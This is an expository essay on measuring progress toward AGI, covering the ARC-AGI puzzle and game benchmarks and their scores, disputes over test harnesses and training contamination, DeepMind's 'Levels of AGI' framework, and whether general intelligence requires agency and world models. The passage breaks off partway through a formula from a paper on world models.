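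OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this because those puzzles were meant for training, but ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. In April 2025, OpenAI released a different, cheaper version of o3, which scored 53% at its medium setting.

The jump from 5% was still a real change, because a reasoning model could solve many hidden puzzles that earlier language models could not. ARC Prize (2025) credits the test with identifying the arrival of such models. But a high score does not require a general-purpose model. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, tiny by current standards, that was trained only on ARC puzzles. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one chip. Its makers designed it around the puzzles,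 for example by preserving the two-dimensional layout of the grids.

The comparison with o3 is inexact because the small network's score of about 76% was on a public set, and developers can adjust a design while checking it against public puzzles. Even so, a system that can do nothing except ARC puzzles scored close to o3's cheaper setting. Vakde, who built a similar network, observes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept in the public evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. Developers can therefore prepare a system for those concepts, even though the rules of the evaluation puzzles are new.

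### A harder version

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used more complex rules. Between two and ten members of the public with no special expertise tried each puzzle, and the designers kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved. Ordinary people can therefore solve each puzzle in the final set, but this doesn't mean that any one of them can solve the whole set. The average score in ARC Prize's study was about 60%.

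When ARC Prize reported results in May 2025, o3 had solved only 3%. Its ability to find new rules had carried over very little to harder puzzles in the same format. Scores then rose quickly, at very different costs:

| System, late 2025 | Score on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 competition | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
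| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $30.57 |

Testers used different hidden sets of puzzles for the competition entries and the commercial models. Commercial models run on their makers' computers, so testers have to send them the puzzles, which creates some risk of a leak. Competition entries run offline with limited computing power, and are tested on a private set.

NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on many artificial puzzles and added test-time training. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq, a small AI company, instead wrote software around Google's existing model. Chollet and colleagues call this kind of method a "refinement loop", in which the system repeatedly proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. The method suits ARC because the examples allow any proposed rule to be checked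 automatically, which is not possible in many ordinary jobs.

Longer reasoning can also be wasteful. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

Researchers were also still using program search. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger describe a search program that uses no neural network and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with NVARC's system, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, so the two methods solved partly different puzzles.

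By February 2026 Google was reporting 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 84.6% for an updated Deep Think. *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026), ARC Prize's page for entrants, gives the competition's target as 85% on the private puzzles within its computing limits. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed that target in the results announced on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing with the Fields Model Initiative in Vienna, came first with 91.25%. The initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), gives the same figures and adds that 3,543 teams took part and that Chen's system used open-source AI without internet access.

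The competition result is stronger evidence than the commercial scores in one respect, because an offline system could not have sent the private puzzles back to its developers. It also weakens the objection that machines could match people only by spending enormous sums. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that engineering was the main obstacle to higher accuracy, but that closing the gap in efficiency would take new ideas. Within a year, four teams had scored above 85% under the competition's limits. Those limits apply to computing during the test, but not to the work of preparing a system beforehand.

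### Signs that models knew the format

ARC Prize's testers give models the grids as digits and do not mention ARC or colours. But when Gemini 3 Deep Think worked through a puzzle, its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC's displays use for those digits. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC material was well represented in the model's training data. They could not tell whether Google had included it deliberately, or how much it helped. The puzzles are public and widely discussed online, so a model could easily pick up the colours by accident.

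Even knowing the colours, the model still had to work out a hidden puzzle's rule from a few examples, with no stored answer to copy. Chollet and colleagues accept this, and say that reasoning models have shown some real ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks. But they are concerned that the public and hidden puzzles are too similar. A model that has practised on enough of the public ones can do well on the hidden ones without being able to handle anything much different. They call this "knowledge overfitting", and keeping the answers secret does not prevent it.

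Developers can also make practice puzzles in bulk. *ARC-GEN* (2025) presents a program that generates ARC examples, and NVARC relied heavily on artificial puzzles. Chollet had warned in 2019 that public level generators let developers raise performance on video games by training on more levels. ARC generators allow the same thing, though each puzzle still has its own rule.

*PotARCin* (2026) raises a different doubt about high scores on ARC-AGI-1. A model may produce the right grid without learning the rule as a reusable skill. PotARCin therefore tests whether models can apply an inferred rule in several closely related ways. For instance, a person who understood the small puzzle above could also say whether a proposed output was correct or make up another example.

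### Whether practice on similar puzzles is task-specific

Whether NVARC's model had task-specific training depends on whether the task is one puzzle or ARC as a whole. Nobody trained the model on the particular rules in the hidden set, so it learned those from the examples. But its developers knew it would have to produce exact answers to coloured-grid puzzles from a few demonstrations, and they trained it for that, which is task-specific training for a family of puzzles. In 2019 Chollet wrote that systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes should not take it, a condition that would exclude most of the successful entries.

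Banning all practice would be too strict, since the public training puzzles exist to teach the format and people also do better on familiar kinds of puzzles. The amount of practice matters, and so does its similarity to the test. One system, CompressARC, used almost no practice. For each puzzle, it trains a new network of only 76,000 weights on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Its designers still built the network for coloured grids, so it had help from design instead of training. The gap between its 4% and the later ARC-AGI-2 scores roughly indicates how much other systems gained from earlier learning, though they also differ from it in many other ways.

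A new test is unknown to developers only when it first appears. o3's score of 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 was therefore better evidence about developer-aware generalisation than the 91.25% scored in December 2026, after about twenty months of work on puzzles of that kind. The later score shows that a machine can learn new rules efficiently within a format its developers know well. This is enough for many practical purposes, because an employer can usually describe the kind of work in advance.

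Passing any single version of ARC would not meet Chollet's standard for AGI. In December 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard prevents developers from preparing for one fixed test, but the verdict depends on how inventive the test designers are and what they count as easy. By the time teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize had already changed the format in a successor made up of unfamiliar games without instructions.

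## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

Every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle comes with solved examples, and the solver knows it must produce an output grid. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, instead gives the player a small video game with no solved examples, rules, explanation of the controls or statement of what counts as winning. This brings the test close to the stronger reading of "without task-specific training or design", which rules out instructions and help during the work.

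According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), testers first tell every AI model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it should reply with its next action. They use the same short message for every game.

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reactions don't matter. The designers assumed only Core Knowledge, as in the earlier puzzles, and used no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". They publish a four-character code for each game and keep its real name private, because the name could give away the goal.

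### Learning to play one game

In the public game cd82, for example, a new player has to find out what the objects are, what the keys do and what the goal is. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the player controls a container of paint and has to reproduce a pattern that appears in the top-left corner. One key turns the container, and another applies the paint.

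ARC Prize divides the work into exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. In cd82, exploration means pressing keys and watching what changes. Modelling means turning those observations into a rule that predicts what happens next. In this game, the rule is that the direction of the container determines which side gets the paint.

The player also has to set a goal. The pattern in the corner could be a decoration or a map, and the player has no reason to prefer one move over another until it guesses that the pattern is something to copy. Planning then means choosing a sequence of turns and dips that reproduces the pattern, and changing the sequence if the paint ends up in the wrong place. In practice these abilities depend on one another, because a player can't tell which observations matter without a goal, but has to do some exploring to find a plausible one.

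The first level of each game is an easy tutorial that a player may pass by luck. In the public game ls20, random play wins it about once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine several mechanics, so the player has to remember what worked earlier and adapt it.

### The games and the human study

ARC Prize set up its own studio to make the games. To check that two games were different enough, the developers compared programs that could solve them. The games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

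The finished test has 135 games in three sets:

- **Public:** 25 games that anyone can play, which show what the format is like.
- **Semi-private:** 55 games for testing commercial models.
- **Fully private:** 55 games for ARC Prize's annual competition.

The private games are harder than the public ones, and most of their mechanics are different. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, which gave developers plenty to train on. ARC Prize does not treat scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games as evidence of progress towards AGI. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human players' moves.

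ARC Prize tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. They got no instructions and had about 20 minutes per game, though half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. Each person received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved.

Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. So, as with ARC-AGI-2, its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games does not mean that a typical person would get a perfect score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from public play records that the average human tester scored 48%.

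### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a player learns, through a score called relative human action efficiency. For each level that the player finishes,

level score = (human baseline ÷ player's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and an AI agent takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason or run calculations between moves without lowering its score.

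ARC Prize ranks everyone who finished the level by how few actions they took and uses the middle person's action count as the baseline. If an even number of people finished, it uses the larger of the two middle counts. People who never finished are left out, so the baseline represents better performance than a typical tester's.

ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise trial and error. The AI company Tufa Labs won a 2025 preview competition with StochasticGoose, a neural network that predicted which actions would change the screen and concentrated on those. It did well partly by trying a great many actions, and its performance collapsed once ARC Prize began scoring efficiency. Its developer, Dries Smit, discusses why in an interview with the podcaster Tim Scarfe.

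Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. The table shows a made-up result.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Added to game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 6.7% |
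| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | | | | | **36.7%** |

If the agent had also finished the last level in 100 actions, its score would have risen to 45%. The overall score is the average across all games.

This result reflects both how many levels an agent finished and how many actions it used, so it is not the share of games solved. An agent that finishes every level in twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on three levels out of five and then gets stuck scores 40%.

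ARC Prize revised the rules in April 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that the original baseline was the second-best of ten people and that an agent got no extra credit for beating it. The current rules use an easier baseline and give some extra credit for efficiency, up to 1.15 times the human level. The paper's text gives 115% as the highest possible score for a level, but its formula squares the 1.15, which gives about 132%. Under both versions, an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by being efficient, because finishing four levels out of five earns at most 10/15, or 66.7%, for the game.

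To save money, the testers stop an agent on any level once it has taken five times the human median number of actions. Even if it went on to finish, it would earn at most about 4% for that level.

### Scores in 2026

In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1%. Under the revised rules, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.50%. By the end of the year, the best models scored close to 100% in one of ARC Prize's two test set-ups. The set-ups use different harnesses, which are the software that passes observations to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

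The standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The provider adapter also keeps the model's earlier reasoning, using features from the model's maker.

| Date of result | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
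| By December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| By December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The highest scores for the three December models come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not specify the harness. These scores were almost certainly obtained with the adapter, because Faisal reports much lower figures for the same models with the standard harness. Those lower figures are less certain because his news report is the only source for them.

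Astra's run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000. Its run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid the people in San Francisco around $13 to $21 a game, based on a typical session of about nine games.

With the standard harness, Astra's score rose with longer reasoning, from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. The total cost fell by almost half because the model needed fewer actions and so fewer rounds of reasoning.

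### How earlier models went wrong

ARC Prize examined 160 gameplay records from two earlier models, GPT-5.5 (which scored 0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%). The researchers wrote a strategy for each public game, used AI coding assistants to compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common mistakes.

The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out how it fitted into the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 saw within six actions that one key turned the container and another applied paint. It never concluded that it should aim the container to copy the pattern, and it scored zero.

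The models also mistook the games for ones from their training data. This prior knowledge made GPT-5.5 worse at ls20, an unfamiliar game about matching key combinations. The model treated it as the Atari game *Breakout* and wasted actions testing ideas that only made sense in *Breakout*.

The last mistake was finishing a level for the wrong reason. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 beat the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept this theory and never recovered. Passing a level is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the game.

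Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory too early, while GPT-5.5 often produced the right one and then dropped it. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect, but its reasoning kept returning to the possibility that the game was *Tetris*, *Frogger* or *Pong*. The official harness may have contributed to this, because OpenAI later found that it discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's models after every action.

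### Turning a game into rules

Astra was much better at building on what it found. ARC Prize reports that it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing down the mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of the position and plan its moves. Notes of this kind for cd82 might look like this invented example:

```
K3: turn container one step right
K5: paint side of canvas facing container
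GOAL: canvas = pattern at top left
PLAN: K3, K3, K5
```

A player who has inferred the rules correctly can work out the result of a sequence of moves before making any of them. This helps a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, where thinking doesn't count as an action. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

Some agents write the rules as a computer program that they can run, an approach known as program induction. A typical agent of this kind works as follows:

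1. It tries a few actions and records what happens.
2. It writes a program that predicts each new screen from the previous one and the action.
3. It compares the predictions with the record and corrects the program where they differ.
4. It uses the program to search for a sequence of moves that should win, and plays that sequence.
5. If the real game does something unexpected, it revises the program.

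The programs in general game playing competitions could also simulate moves in advance, but they received the complete rules. An agent on ARC-AGI-3 has to infer the rules from very little play.

In DreamTeam, listed in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, six agents with fixed roles build and revise a shared, runnable model of the game. Its developers reported a score of 38.1% on the public set in May 2026, at a cost of $18,000. ARC Prize does not normally verify community scores, and the public games are easier, so this result is not comparable with those in the table.

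Other agents use code mainly to manage their memory. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets a model write Python programs to search the record of everything it has seen and done. Tufa Labs won the first interim prize of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition in June with a similar agent, The Duck. According to ARC Prize, The Duck runs a small open model that treats each game as a programming problem. It writes a few lines of Python, takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. Its developers found that it played worse with tools they had designed by hand than when it improvised.

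The second-place agent, Reki, chose its actions directly from images of the screen. It also had hand-written rules that favoured clicking on small shapes with rare colours, because these were more likely to be buttons. The rules are a modest example of task-specific design, since they build in a guess about how these games work.

Tufa Labs also won the final competition, with 72.56% on the fully private games, according to Faisal, but the $700,000 grand prize remained unclaimed. The winning paper, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, described an agent that uses code to search its complete history, as the Duke harness does. The competition result is evidence that offline systems can also learn many of these games, although developers built those systems for the test.

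### The harness dispute

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, it decided to keep harnesses out of its official results as far as possible. It wanted to measure the model's general intelligence rather than the human intelligence that went into designing a system for the test. It also argued that a future AGI would not need people to prepare special help for each new task.

Its main evidence came from the Duke harness. On a version of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way. Opus 4.6 could evidently read the screen and choose sensible actions, since it played TR87 well with the harness. But the harness did not give it a general ability to play unfamiliar games.

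ARC Prize and The Decoder describe this as a contrast between a known game and an unfamiliar one, which is doubtful because the researchers developed the harness on three other games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) without access to the full public set. If TR87 was also new to them, the harness carried over to at least one unfamiliar game. The result would then show that the harness worked unevenly, which is a weaker objection.

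#### Discarded reasoning

In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official harness was making its models look worse than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, although it had solved an open mathematical problem and finished the game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI looked at the records and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, leaving only its past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

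OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarises older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

Chollet largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

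ARC Prize now publishes results for both set-ups. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the provider adapter keeps the model's reasoning and also compacts long conversations.

#### Ordinary memory or outside help

There is a strong case for treating stored reasoning as ordinary memory. A person playing cd82 remembers why she pressed a key, and nobody considers that help. Making her forget everything except her notes after each move would test an unusual condition. The adapter also adds no information about the game, since the stored reasoning is what the model worked out while playing. OpenAI also points out that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that its products work the same way.

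On the other hand, a model in the standard harness can still remember things by writing them down, and deciding what to write is part of managing a long task. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% under these conditions and Argon scored 49.8%, although their scores with adapters were almost the same. The standard harness therefore seems to measure a real difference between the models. Outsiders also cannot read the reasoning state that the adapter keeps, and each company can supply different features. Chollet acknowledges that this makes it harder to compare models fairly.

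TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes this objection further. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW also criticises reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses.

That criticism is fair, but TNW's headline gives the harness too much credit. Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's experiment and scored only 38.3%, even on the easier public games. With the standard harness, the score of OpenAI's best model rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September. The model had clearly improved, and the adapter let it use more of its ability.

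The 96.7% result also casts some doubt on the idea that the adapter helps mainly by storing private reasoning, because there should be very little reasoning to store when reasoning effort is set to "none". Much of the gain may instead come from the compacted record of earlier play.

Whether memory counts as outside help depends largely on where its contents came from. The software company Agno gave Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper Google model, notes that GPT-5.6 had written about what it learned from the games. Agno reported that Gemini's score on the public set rose from 37.33 to 96.42. Sharing notes this way could be very useful to a business, but GPT-5.6 had already done much of the discovery. Astra had to make its own discoveries in each game, so its adapter score is better evidence that it can learn without task-specific help.

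The standard harness is still useful for comparing how well models manage with limited notes. For someone deciding whether to use Astra, the adapter result is more relevant because it relies on settings similar to those in OpenAI's products.

### Saturation and ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize had said in advance that to beat ARC-AGI-3, a system would have to match or exceed human efficiency, on average, across private games it had not seen. With the adapter, Astra essentially met this standard on the semi-private set.

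ARC Prize does regard the result as progress. In spring 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that Chollet would see a rapid rise in scores as real progress towards AGI. OpenAI's announcement of Astra quotes Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, calling it "a meaningful step change" in learning to handle novel environments.

But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games cover only a few of the skills people learn. Unlike most jobs, each game is small, waits for the player's next move and lets the player restart a level after a mistake.

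The scores also do not show how much preparation the leading models had. As with the earlier puzzles, developers can train a model on thousands of similar games even when the test games are private. ARC Prize tries to discount systems trained this way, but outsiders cannot check everything in a commercial model's training.

ARC Prize is developing a successor, ARC-AGI-4, and aims to release it in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. They believe leading AI systems can now work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally, so they want tasks in which the system must come up with the idea itself.

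Such a test will be harder to design than a set of games. A program can check automatically whether a player has won a game, but a new idea may be valuable in a way the designers did not foresee. ARC Prize has always chosen tasks that ordinary people can do without training. If ARC-AGI-4 instead requires inventions that most people could not produce, a model could fail it and still learn as well as most people do.

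## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and the place of autonomy

The ARC tests measure how well a system learns one kind of puzzle or game. They don't establish how good it has to be at other things to count as AGI, or whether it has to work unsupervised. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), a Google DeepMind team that included Shane Legg, addressed both questions in *Position*, usually called "Levels of AGI". The paper grades AI systems by performance and generality and puts autonomy on a separate scale.

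### Performance and generality

Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The table combines the two and gives examples the team chose in 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks |
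| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a writing checker | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

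The percentiles are relative to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. A Competent AGI must at least match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on some. In September 2023 the team rated leading language models Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most tasks, and so Emerging AGI overall.

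Different definitions of AGI correspond to different levels. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived fits the Emerging level. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do most economically valuable work better than people, which the DeepMind team considers closer to Exceptional. People using different definitions can therefore agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

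Morris and colleagues also require a general system to be able to learn new skills, because they argue that developers cannot prepare it in advance for every possible use. Apart from this requirement, they judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it acquired the ability, so separately trained skills count too.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* dismisses this definition as infeasible for the same reasons it dismisses Legg and Hutter's, including that both stress performance over adaptation. This criticism overlooks the definition's learning requirement and overstates what the definition demands, since a Competent AGI needs only median skill in most of the cognitive tasks people do.

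The team want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, but they did not propose a test themselves, and they hesitate to fix the share of tasks a system would have to pass. They also warn that a test can overstate how well a system works for its users. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert for the quality of its pictures, which depended partly on the skill of whoever wrote the prompt. They thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most people found it hard to write good prompts and skilled users were selling theirs.

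Later work has tried to fill gaps in the levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) takes them as a first step and sets out the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, because existing benchmarks miss much of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the levels for being explicit about generality and autonomy, but notes that they have no set procedure for revision and that the choice of benchmarks remains linked to Google DeepMind, whose own systems would be graded.

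### A separate scale for autonomy

The autonomy scale describes how a person and an AI system divide the work. The last column gives the kind of system the team thought would probably make each arrangement workable.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | System likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
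| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does subtasks | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant that acts alone | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

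Morris and colleagues left autonomy out of their definition of AGI because it depends on people's decisions as well as on the system's abilities. A hospital might forbid a program to prescribe drugs without a doctor's signature, for legal reasons unrelated to how well it prescribes. If the definition required autonomy, a change in the law could make the same program AGI without any change in its abilities. Their definition therefore depends on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use.

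Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people can choose not to grant it. In the team's example, even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, people may still want manual ones for teaching learners, driving tests, pleasure, or weather that stops the sensors from working. The team also assumes that a fully autonomous system, at the Agent level, would act as people intend and know when to consult them.

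### Degrees of generality

The table of levels has no column between narrow and general. The team classes both a calculator and a car that could drive itself anywhere as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the framework a valuable starting point but argue that generality comes in degrees. Their scale rises from one task to a family of related tasks, such as board games, then to several different fields, most fields of human thought, and finally all of them.

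They grade three other properties of agents in the same way, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much a system can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity is how far a system can break a goal into parts and balance them against one another.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
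|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These grades are the two researchers' judgments rather than measurements, but they show that a more autonomous system can be less general. Waymo's car is the most autonomous of the four and less general than a chatbot from 2022. The grades also apply to a system in a particular setting, so the same language model can have much higher efficacy once developers connect it to a browser or a bank account.

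The top level of the goal complexity scale combines two abilities that are better kept separate, interpreting vague objectives and generating goals of one's own. An assistant can work out what a muddled request means without choosing its own aims, and only the ability to interpret helps the person making the request.

### From unseen tasks to agency

Many people nevertheless expect an AGI to be an agent, and the demand for unseen tasks gives them a reason. Their argument runs as follows:

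1. Nobody has prepared the system for the task, so some of the information it needs is missing and it has to find it.
2. Nobody has specified exactly what counts as success, so it has to settle that.
3. Nobody has laid out the steps, so it has to plan them.
4. Nobody has arranged to catch its mistakes, so it has to notice them.
5. A system that does all this is an agent, so an AGI has to be an agent.

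Suppose a hotel owner asks an AI system why bookings from Germany have fallen. The system might have to decide whether she wants a cause or a remedy, choose what to check first, search the booking records, and read the hotel's German web page. If it suspects that a change to the page caused the fall, it might have to drop that explanation on finding that bookings fell before the change. This work takes agency, whereas translating an email into German takes hardly any, even if the email is unlike any in the system's training data.

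The less information people put in the prompt, the more the system must find. Under the weaker reading of "without task-specific training or design", people can supply all of it, as ARC-AGI-2 does with its solved examples. That works when whoever sets the task knows which information matters, but the hotel owner asked because she doesn't know.

A vague request also doesn't specify what would count as success, and in ARC-AGI-3 the player gets no goal beyond winning. The hotel's assistant has an advantage because it can ask the owner. Morris and colleagues include knowing when to ask for help among the skills an AGI needs, so in their view, asking the user a question doesn't make a system less general.

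Planning matters only when a task has several steps. A person could write the steps into the prompt, but an employer who has to do that for every job gains little from the system. Error-checking also matters more in longer tasks. A person can check a translated email in a minute, but an early mistake in a long investigation may invalidate all the work that depends on it, and a reviewer might have to redo the work to find it. Researchers can measure how often people still have to step in.

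So the argument holds for tasks that are long, vague or dependent on information nobody has collected, but not for short, self-contained ones, however new they are. Much paid work is of the first kind, so a system that could do as wide a range of tasks as people do would need considerable agency, even though many new tasks require none.

A system can have agency without permission to act alone. A hotel's AI assistant, for example, could investigate, draft a new German web page and leave the owner to publish it. A thermostat acts all winter without anyone's approval but has almost no agency. Permission does affect what a system can become able to do when it can learn only by acting. A person learning to use unfamiliar heating controls has to press the buttons, and an assistant that needed approval for each press would learn very slowly. A simulator or test account can often give it room to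 experiment.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "autonomy". The textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations and learning. In this sense, handling unseen tasks requires autonomy almost by definition. But this sense concerns where a system's knowledge comes from, not who approves its actions. Company definitions also differ in emphasis. According to *Defining AI Agents*, OpenAI defines agents by their independence in doing a user's tasks, while Anthropic defines them by the model's control over how it does them.

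### What a capable agent must know about its world

An agent that plans several steps ahead needs some idea of what its actions will lead to. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this requires an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine can simply react to what it senses. DQN, for example, played Atari games without such a model.

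Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a world model, whether or not anybody meant to give it one. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use the term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. They assume the following:

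- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. Its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the complete state and does not choose at random.
- It can pursue goals made up of as many as *n* sub-goals in sequence, including either-or goals. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine step by step or else find an engineer.
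- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, so δ is a limit on how often it fails where success was possible.

An outsider who sees only the agent's choices can then work out the probability *P* that a given action leads to a given state. The estimate, *P̂*, satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

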